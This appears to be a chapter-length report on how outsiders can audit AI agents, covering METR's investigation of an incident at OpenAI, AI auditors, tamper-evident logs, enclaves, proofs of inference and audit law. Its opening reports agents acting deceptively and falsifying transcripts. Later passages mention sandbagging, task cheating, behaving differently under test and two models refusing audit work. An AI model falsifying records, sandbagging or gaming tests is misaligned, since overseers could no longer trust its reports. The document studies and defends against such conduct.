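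They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, although the original plan was two days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI provided the computing for this free of charge, worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. METR took no other payment.

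The AI readers made mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. One summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the reader. METR found no case of a reader lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. The investigators concluded that careful people with enough time would have made fewer errors, but that people alone could not have read the material in six days.

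The records weren't entirely reliable either. Agents had falsified parts of more than 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments, and a search by the AI readers missed some of these cases. Most transcripts also lacked a little of the agent's activity. To estimate how much was missing overall, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. The estimate was that the team had slightly over 90% of the relevant activity. The subsidy agent's assessor could similarly take 100 letters that households received and look for the record of each.

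METR also depended on OpenAI for what it could see. The first set contained only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack, and METR received the fuller set on the third visit. The team could not question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

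### How reliably does AI audit AI?

METR could not say how many errors its AI readers had made, because nobody had the correct answers. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, used older records in which people had already labelled the misbehaviour. When the AI auditors were set to raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless records, the best ones caught nearly all the cases of agents cheating on a task and about 80% of the sandbagging. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because researchers had told the models to sabotage the task and then removed the instruction from the record. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the work.

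These results are good, but they are less useful when violations are rare. Suppose 40 of the subsidy agent's 40,000 records in a month contain a violation. An auditor that catches 80% of violations finds 32, misses eight and raises about 2,000 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct, and caseworkers who spend three minutes on each warning need about 100 hours to find the 32 violations.

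Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are unsuitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. If the auditor flags a share F of the records, catches a share c of the violations and raises false alarms on a share f of the harmless records, then:

share of violations = (F − f) ÷ (c − f)

This works well when violations are common. If 10% of records contain a violation, the auditor flags 12.5% of all records, and the formula gives 10%. If the assessor used a false-alarm rate of 4.9% instead of the true 5%, the formula would give 10.1%. In the example with 40 violations, the auditor flags 5.075% of records, and the formula gives 0.1%. But the same small error in the false-alarm rate would change that to 0.23%, more than twice the true figure. For rare violations, the assessor needs a more specific check, such as a program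 that lists every case in which the agent opened the register entry of a household that hadn't made a claim.

### Reporting the result

Published results often leave out what a reader needs to calculate a bound. Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures by leading developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number of trials. Even complete counts may not be comparable. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one result each from several developers. OpenAI counted repeated attempts at a single task, Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. The paper adds that a "0%" reported without the number of trials may have been rounded down from a nonzero rate.

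A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a clean result supports a conclusion about daily use only if the agent treats test claims and real ones alike. The assessor should state this assumption next to the figures. For the leak requirement, the main entries could look like this:

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Version | Agent 4.2 with its normal safeguards; 300 repeated claims showed no sign of a change during the test |
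| Access | Black-box, plus the agent's logs; no access to the model's internals |
| Cases | 3,000 letters about claims based on 1,000 real bills, three versions of each |
| Leaks found | 0 |
| Check | Search program that found 27 of 30 planted leaks |
| 95% upper bound | About 0.11% if the versions are independent, 0.33% if all three always behave alike |
| Meaning for the city | Between two and seven leaks a day remain possible |
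| Not tested | Handwritten bills; claims in languages other than the city's official one |

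## Records that outsiders can trust

The assessor's report on leaks relied partly on logs that the software firm keeps. If a household complains about a refusal, someone at the firm could change the recorded reason before the assessor reads it. An assessor should therefore ask who could have altered each record without anyone noticing.

### Four grades of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander, whose protocol also grades who controls an assessor and which components it shares with the agent, sort records into four grades.

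| Grade | Record | Tampering it exposes | Tampering it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account, such as a monthly summary of its refusals | None | All |
| 1 | Ordinary logs that the provider controls | The agent changes its story | An employee or the hosting company edits the log |
| 2 | Signed entries in a log whose state outsiders have witnessed | The same, plus any later edit by the operator, host or provider | The provider writes a false entry from the start |
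| 3 | Records made inside attested execution | The same, plus false entries from the start | Someone breaks the hardware's protection or obtains its keys |

A log gets grade 1 only if the agent can't write to it afterwards. The agents that METR investigated at OpenAI had falsified parts of some transcripts.

An audit's evidence gets the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. If 299 refusals are in a witnessed log and the disputed one is only in the firm's ordinary log, the finding about that refusal has grade 1. The four faults in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model never require more than grade 2. When they added a fifth, a provider that fabricates records from the start, every audit with evidence below grade 3 had a worst result of zero. The city mostly needs to worry about someone rewriting an embarrassing refusal after a complaint, so it should get to grade 2 first, which is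 also much cheaper than grade 3.

### How a log reveals a later edit

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can in practice find a second text with the same hash.

Suppose the subsidy agent makes four decisions and refuses claim 102 because it mistakes a yearly income of €18,000 for a monthly one. After the household complains, an employee changes the recorded reason to a missing bill. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

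| Part of the log | When the agent decided | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | Claim 101, paid €310: a3f1 | a3f1 |
| Entry 2 | Claim 102, refused, monthly income €18,000: 7c09 | Claim 102, refused, no energy bill: e65b |
| Entry 3 | Claim 103, paid €95: 52de | 52de |
| Entry 4 | Claim 104, passed to a caseworker: 1b8d | 1b8d |
| Entries 1 and 2 combined | 90c4 | 3fa7 |
| Entries 3 and 4 combined | d81e | d81e |
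| Root | 6b52 | c019 |

The software first hashes each entry. It then joins the hashes of entries 1 and 2 and hashes the result, which gives 90c4. It does the same with entries 3 and 4, then hashes the two results together to get the root, 6b52, which depends on every character in the log. That evening, the city sends the root to outside witnesses, such as the council's audit committee and a tenants' association. The employee can later recalculate every hash in the city's copy, but can't change the 6b52 that the witnesses hold.

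An assessor can check one refusal without seeing the other claims. The city provides entry 2 and a proof of inclusion, which consists of the hash of entry 1 (a3f1) and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4 (d81e). The assessor hashes entry 2, joins the result with a3f1 and hashes again, then does the same with d81e. The original entry produces 6b52, and the edited one produces c019. Each further hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the log can hold, so a year's log of 500,000 decisions needs 19 hashes, or about 600 bytes.

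A proof of consistency shows that the log has only grown. If the agent makes two more decisions the next day, with a combined hash of 44b7, the new root is the hash of the old root, 6b52, and 44b7 together. Witnesses already hold the old root, so they can repeat this calculation once they receive 44b7. If the city had changed or removed one of the first four entries, the result wouldn't match the new root.

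The entries also need digital signatures to show which copy of the agent wrote each one. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The witnesses have to compare roots with one another, or the city could keep two logs and show each witness a different one. If the city publishes a root once a day, in the evening, someone can still edit up to 2,000 decisions before then. Publishing every hour reduces that to about 250.

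None of this is new or expensive. Public logs of this kind already record the certificates that identify websites, and IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2023), a draft from an internet standards body, extends the method to other signed statements. The log can't restore the original text, and the household's letter may be the only other copy of the real reason, so the city also needs backups.

### What attested hardware adds

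A witnessed log can't stop the firm from recording a false reason, but attestation makes this much harder. It relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner normally can't read or change. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software in it and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. If the key for signing log entries exists only inside the enclave, a valid signature on an entry shows that the attested software wrote it.

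An assessor of the subsidy agent would compare the attestation with the published hash of the agent's software, confirm that the signing key belongs to that enclave, and check each entry's signature, inclusion and consistency. Software can do all of this, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of entries.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs the audit itself in an enclave. The developer loads its encrypted model and the assessor loads encrypted test questions and scoring code, so neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the test and attests to the score and to hashes of the model, the code and the questions. A public log stores the attestation.

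The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. The enclave had no GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs such models, so the model had to be compressed to four bits per parameter.

| | Enclave | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

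At these prices, the enclave costs 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report a factor of 21.7, but that compares an ordinary processor without an enclave to the GPU. If a subsidy claim takes 1,000 tokens, a test of 300 claims would take 45 hours and cost about $17, which is acceptable for an audit. Daily operation would need 13 enclaves running around the clock. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

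Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the same audit on hardware from several makers lets readers choose which attestation to believe, but it also gives thieves more chances to steal the model, because they need to break only one enclave.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign that planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. Afterwards, the routing company OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves. Three providers are a small sample, and the disconnection doesn't show that the enclaves failed. But prompts can pass through other companies' systems on the way to an enclave, and an attestation of the enclave doesn't cover those systems.

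### Proofs about a model

Cryptographic proofs can let outsiders check a model's output without trusting the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code, similar to a hash, that ties it to one set of model parameters. For each answer, it then proves that the committed model produced this output from this input. The software expresses the computation as a huge set of equations, which all hold only if every step was correct. It uses random numbers that the provider can't choose to combine the equations into a short check, which will almost certainly fail if any step was wrong. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the parameters.

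*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies cryptographic proofs to audits. A developer runs a benchmark, proves that the model produced each answer, and publishes the answers and proofs together, so that anyone can confirm the score without seeing the model. Proving a single step of the largest language model tested took 46 minutes, though it had only 250,000 parameters.

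Less than three years later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype that can handle a model with 400 billion parameters. FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model normally, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). In the same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a system that uses one GPU to prove whole replies from models with about 32 billion parameters, and Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) described one that doesn't require providers to change how they run their models.

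| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 0.25 million parameters | 46 minutes per step | 0.7 MB | Needs a 219 GB file to make proofs |
| Anthropic's FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | By default, checks only one token of output |
| Solberg's Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MB | Many proofs together reveal the model |
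| Song's FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds | 8 MB | No complete proof yet that its faster method hides the model |

If each claim used 4,096 tokens, Sable would cost the city 6.4 cents per claim, or $128 a day for all 2,000 claims. Three GPUs could keep up, but the proofs would fill more than 260 GB a day. Sable is also unsuitable for secret models, because about 19,000 proofs would reveal the parameters, and the city would produce that many in less than ten days. This isn't a problem for a model whose weights can already be downloaded.

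The city would also have to use a slightly different model. Ordinary inference rounds numbers differently depending on the hardware and on which requests it processes together, so there is no single correct result to prove. Sable replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard text, this version and the original ranked the same next token first 86.3% of the time. For two newer models, the whole-number versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on a knowledge test and a mathematics test. An assessor would still have to test the whole-number version, because the city would use it to decide claims.

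Solberg, who has a stake in the comparison, points out that a reply can also pass FlashProve's check after someone has cut it short. If the agent wrote "Your claim is refused. You can appeal within 30 days" and the provider removed the second sentence, the first would still pass. However, FlashProve hides the model's parameters, and its proofs are much smaller than Sable's.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less computation but accepts some uncertainty. The provider puts all the intermediate values of a computation into a hash tree like the one above, and the checker inspects a sample. For Llama-2-7B, committing to the values took about six milliseconds, while an earlier system that proves every step needed 388 seconds. One check may miss a fraud, but Anchuri and colleagues intend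 the method for audits, where repeated queries make detection increasingly likely.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that existing proofs cover a single run of the model, so when an agent uses a tool, a dishonest provider could still invent what the tool returned. For example, a valid proof could show that the model refused claim 102 after receiving an income figure of €18,000 a month, even if the register never supplied it. The simplest remedy is for the register to sign its answers so that the assessor can check them separately.

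### Is the deployed version the tested one?

These tools let an assessor check that the system in use is the version tested, more reliably than by comparing answers on repeated claims. During the test, the assessor records hashes of the model's parameters, the instructions, the tool definitions, the permissions and the safeguards. In daily operation, an enclave attests to the same list. Any difference shows that somebody has changed the system, whether deliberately or through an honest mistake such as installing the wrong file. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, each reply to a user carries an attestation that links the prompt, the reply, the model and its audit score.

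Without an enclave, the assessor can use what South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". The agent decides immediately, and the firm stores what it needs to prove the decision later. The assessor then picks past decisions at random and demands proof that the committed model made them. If the firm secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of claims, 60 random challenges would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). At Sable's price, the 60 challenges would cost about $4. The firm must store its commitments in a witnessed log when the agent decides, so that it can't choose a convenient version after learning which claims the assessor picked.

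A matching hash can mislead if it covers the wrong thing. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safeguards that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off. Its name and version matched the announcement, and attesting the package wouldn't have revealed the problem. The software therefore has to record which rules it actually loaded.

Compression causes a similar problem. The enclave in *Attestable Audits* can certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but the developer may then deploy the original instead. The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on the knowledge test than the original. Certifying that one model came from the other doesn't guarantee that both will decide claims the same way, so the city should insist on a test of the version it will use.

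### Genuine records can be incomplete

Even a record that nobody has altered may cover only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite measurements by a provider of verification tools that hashed the content of 3,413 public web addresses. The provider excluded 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the content. In 74 cases, the software stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit for one reading. The other eight were compressed files cut off at the same limit. Each hash was correct and the provider could have signed it, but it covered only the beginning of a file.

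The subsidy agent could do the same with a bill for a whole building. If the bill has 40 pages and the agent's software reads only the first ten, the log will contain a valid hash of those ten pages. An assessor who sees the signature may assume that the agent considered the entire bill. Better signatures or hardware can't correct this.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state its scope separately from its grade. The scope should show whether the reading finished, which population the record came from, and what was left out and why. For the building's bill, the entry would be "10 of 40 pages read; rest over the size limit". If a record doesn't state its scope, the assessor may draw conclusions only about what it demonstrably covers.

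Whole decisions can also be missing from the log, and a hash tree can't reveal an entry that nobody added. To find them, the assessor needs a count from a source that the log's keeper doesn't control. Suppose the city's bank made 1,800 subsidy payments on one day and the log contains 1,788. Matching payments to entries one by one may show 1,785 pairs, 15 payments without an entry and three entries without a payment. The three may be payments that the bank will make the next day, but somebody has to explain the 15. Refusals leave no trace at the bank, so the assessor should compare those with the mailing company's records.

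No record can prove that a decision was right. The city could store the refusal of claim 102 in a witnessed log, run the agent in an enclave and obtain a proof of every calculation. The records would be genuine, but the refusal would still be wrong because the recorded income was wrong. Good records make such an error much easier to trace, but someone has to compare the income with a payslip to discover it.

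### Households' privacy

A fuller log reveals more about people who ask for help with an energy bill. A complete record of one claim may contain an income, a bank account and a letter mentioning an illness. The usual way to protect such data is to delete them when the city no longer needs them, but a tamper-evident log is designed to make deletions visible. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this conflict and suggest limiting tamper protection to the records that an audit's conclusions depend on. That helps, but the city can't know in advance which refusals people will dispute, so it has to protect at least every decision and its reasons.

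The witnesses need only the root, so the entries themselves can stay out of the shared log, in a restricted database. However, a hash can still reveal private data. When the household with claim 102 checks its own entry, it receives the hash of the neighbouring entry. If it knows that entry's claim number and format, it can try every income from €0 to €20,000 until the hash matches, which takes a computer less than a second. The software should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, which makes guessing impractical.

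The random number also makes deletion possible. When the period for complaints and audits ends, the city erases the entry and its random number but keeps the hash, so the rest of the log can still be verified. Assessors can no longer examine that decision, but the household can still prove years later what the agent recorded if its letter contains the exact entry and the random number.

Sable's proofs about a model also need care because they aren't zero-knowledge. When one proof covers several requests, everyone who checks it can learn all the prompts. To prevent this, the city would have to produce a separate proof for each household's claim or let only the assessor see the proofs.

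Assessors could also ask questions about the records without reading them. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes placing an AI auditor in an enclave between the owner of private data and an outsider with questions about it. All parties can inspect the auditor's source code, and the enclave keeps nothing after the session. The tenants' association could ask whether any refusal last month lacked the name of an official, and get an answer without seeing any household's details. The attestation would show that the agreed auditor had run, but running in an enclave doesn't stop a language model from overlooking a letter. The city should therefore also let a person bound to secrecy read a small random sample.

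## Rights of access in law, contract and practice

An assessor needs access to a log to check it for tampering. The city's assessor may get that access through a law, the city's contract with the software firm, or the goodwill of the companies involved. Governments and AI companies announced many outside checks in 2026, but few of those checks cover an agent that decides on energy subsidies.

### The EU's AI Act

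The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which it lists by use. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, so the subsidy agent would almost certainly count. It also includes systems that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The entry on insurance covers only life and health policies, so it doesn't cover an agent that settles claims for water damage.

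A high-risk agent must log events automatically, and people must be able to override and stop it. The city, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must tell households that it uses such a system and, before the first use, assess the effects on their rights. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is short, because a household that received a refusal in January and finds a lawyer in August may learn that the city has lawfully deleted the record.

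Before a high-risk system goes on the market, someone has to confirm that it meets the Act's requirements. Under internal control, the developer examines its own documentation and quality management, then signs a declaration. The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised for this work.

| Use of the agent | On the high-risk list? | Who assesses it before use |
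|---|---|---|
| Deciding on public benefits | Yes | The developer |
| Selecting job applicants | Yes | The developer |
| Judging creditworthiness | Yes | The developer |
| Identifying people remotely by their faces | Yes | The developer or a notified body if the developer has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Settling water-damage claims | No | Nobody, under these rules |

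The law treats the subsidy agent as high-risk but accepts the software firm's assessment of its own product. The firm's declaration carries legal weight because a national market surveillance authority can check it later. The authority can demand the documentation, the training and test data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can also obtain documentation and ask for a test of the system. A tenants' association can complain to the market surveillance authority, but the Act gives it no right to examine the agent.

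The duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until then, a city that wants its supplier to meet these requirements has to put them in the contract.

Households have an older right under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to an explanation of fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract for about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she could demand an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a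 court, which weighs the company's secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The right helps people contest a refusal but covers only their own case, so a subtenant could learn why the agent refused one claim and still not know whether it refuses subtenants more often than homeowners.

### American states and the White House accord

Recent US audit laws mostly concern developers of the most advanced models. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes what Illinois, California and Virginia enacted in 2026. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on some of these bills.

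Illinois has gone furthest, requiring developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to commission an independent audit every year, with rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. A city there could read the audit of the model inside its subsidy agent, but nobody would have examined the agent itself. California is setting standards for assessors and creating a public register, and only registered assessors may offer or conduct AI audits. The register can keep out incompetent firms, but if officials interpreted "audit" broadly, it could also keep out the university groups and newspapers that test systems uninvited. Virginia has so far only asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license assessors.

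Participation is voluntary at the federal level. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order of June 2026 lets the government examine the national security risks of advanced systems for up to a month before release if the developer agrees. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft for Congress, contains a section on audits by independent verification organisations, but it is not law.

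On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives all their reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The accord is two pages long and creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

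In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore comply through either a thorough examination or a narrow review by a firm that had helped design the controls. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also asks for rules, partly because they would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors.

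Both critics work for firms that sell audits, and Desai runs one. Stricter qualifications would bring such firms business and keep out some competitors. Their complaint is still serious. The Gujarat experiment showed how much auditors' reports can change when the audited plant no longer chooses and pays the auditor, and the accord lets companies decide how their auditors are chosen and paid.

### Standards for the assessors

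Standards could fill part of this gap. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, including their competence and impartiality. These systems are the policies and procedures a company uses to handle AI, such as how it approves an update. The software firm could hold a valid certificate even if its agent refused half of all subtenants' claims, because the certifier examines the firm's procedures and does not measure the agent's decisions. As Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, the standard deals with who controls the certifier. It does not cover whether the certifier's AI tools run on the same model as the agent.

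The United Kingdom has chosen to build up the AI assurance profession before requiring anyone to use it. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out plans for a voluntary code of ethics, work towards professional certification for assessors, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. It gives assessors no right to enter a company. A UK risk-management toolkit for public bodies recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" and logs that make a system auditable. Ghanem and Al-Bander criticise the toolkit for not specifying how independent the testers must be or how much a log proves. Its recommendations could be met by testers from another team in the same organisation and a log that the supplier can edit.

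A commercial scheme described by Desai comes closer to what a city needs. The American accountants' association AICPA and the certifier AIUC now offer a service that combines SOC 2, a common audit of a company's data controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Repeated tests would catch some faults that arrive with updates, but a city would still have to check whether any of the test cases resembled its own claims. Accreditation doesn't solve that problem, and CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that reliable evaluations remain very difficult to construct.

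### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

In the main calculation, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scored 0.40 would comply by publishing that figure. Other laws against discrimination still apply, which gives an employer with a bad result a good reason not to publish it.

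For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no automated hiring tool. Others may have decided that theirs didn't count, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. An employer can argue that the recruiter's impression counts for more than the score, even if the recruiter confirms nearly every score.

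The employer makes this judgement itself and doesn't have to publish it. From outside, an employer that uses no tool therefore looks the same as one that uses a tool and ignores the law, a situation the researchers called "null compliance". Because of this, nobody could use the few audits published in the first months of enforcement to estimate how many employers complied, let alone how many tools were fair.

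Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law and concluded that it had not created an effective system of audits. Auditors had trouble getting data, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The 2026 accord again leaves open who counts as one.

The State Comptroller's review of enforcement, published in December 2025, found that the city department in charge relied mainly on complaints and received two about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them about it. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 line, 75% of their calls about such tools did not reach the right department.

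The department had also examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors' cases were unproven, and 32 companies are too few to describe a whole city. But because both teams examined the same companies, the difference must come from how they examined them.

The Center for Democracy and Technology criticises the law's narrow scope, but the law also leaves the regulator unable to tell which audits are missing. A better law would make every employer above a certain size declare whether it uses an automated tool. Inspectors could then pick 50 of the "no" answers at random each year and check them. Neither step requires any advance in auditing AI.

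### Assessors inside AI companies

Outsiders currently get their deepest access through voluntary agreements with the companies that build the models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this should let evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to staff directly.

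According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR was the first to receive such access, in October. Anthropic wants evaluators to share evidence and reasoned conclusions about information that it can't publish itself. It also says they should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

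The new terms differ most from the old ones on publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an earlier agreement. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. That is somewhat reassuring, but readers see only the reviews that a company has not vetoed. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto under the October agreement.

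OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

| | METR's review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report | METR at Anthropic from October 2026 | OpenAI's four assessors from November 2026 |
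|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The internal risk report only | Employee-like access for six people | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic could veto it | No veto | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Any part of the review | Sensitive non-public information; METR can disclose that redactions took place and whether they mattered | Confidential information |
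| Who can end it | Either side, by not agreeing to another review | Anthropic, since the commitment is voluntary | OpenAI, since the commitment is voluntary |

The right to redact can be almost as important as a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose these redactions because its approach to risk assessment, published on 14 October, includes a right to do so. It also listed which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't.

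A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the missing parts. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide them and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The public therefore knows METR's finding that Anthropic's models are probably improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and its uncertain estimate that AI accounts for most of the acceleration. It has to take much of the evidence on trust. Relying on METR's word is better than relying on Anthropic's, since METR has no model to sell, but outsiders still can't repeat the assessment.

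In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". Writing before the October terms were public, Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR discloses the social ties. The last point is the strongest, because Amodei had compared the plan to bank supervision, and a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Withdrawing METR's authority would embarrass Anthropic, since journalists and rivals would notice at once, but the risk of embarrassment is a weaker safeguard than a law.

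METR's proposals also cover investigations after an AI system misbehaves. A July 2026 entry in its *Updates* discusses how outsiders could investigate, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. In the OpenAI investigation described earlier, the team got the fuller set of transcripts only on its third visit, which shows why access should be settled in advance.

All these agreements concern a few companies that build frontier models. The assessors ask whether a model might deceive its developers, attack other systems or speed up AI research. A city whose agent runs on such a model benefits indirectly from the answers, but the six people at Anthropic will not examine whether the subsidy agent can read a landlord's letter. Most organisations that let agents decide about people have no embedded assessor, and they may have no outside assessor at all unless a law or a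 customer requires one.

### Cost, secrecy and security

Companies give three main reasons for limiting outside checks. The first is cost. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up embedded evaluation, and METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic admits there is still no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Desai adds that expensive assessments could shut out smaller developers, and wants the requirements to match the risk.

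The sums are much smaller for a decision agent. A yearly audit at the $400,000 assumed earlier would add 80 cents to the cost of each of one city's 500,000 claims, or two cents if 40 cities shared it. Some useful checks cost even less. New York's selection ratios, for example, require only counts of applicants and results. A firm that sells one agent to one small town has a better case for an exemption, though households there would be just as exposed to the agent's errors.

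Secrecy is harder to dismiss, since developers do have details worth protecting. But they don't have to be the only judges of what is secret. In the Austrian credit case, the Court of Justice left that decision to an authority or a court that sees the material. A similar arrangement for audits would let a regulator read the full report and decide which redactions to allow. Anthropic alone decided what to remove from METR's assessment. Its reason may well have been sound, but even a parliamentary committee couldn't check it.

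The third objection is that each outsider with access gives thieves another way to reach confidential information. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and someone later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. To limit the damage from any leak, METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

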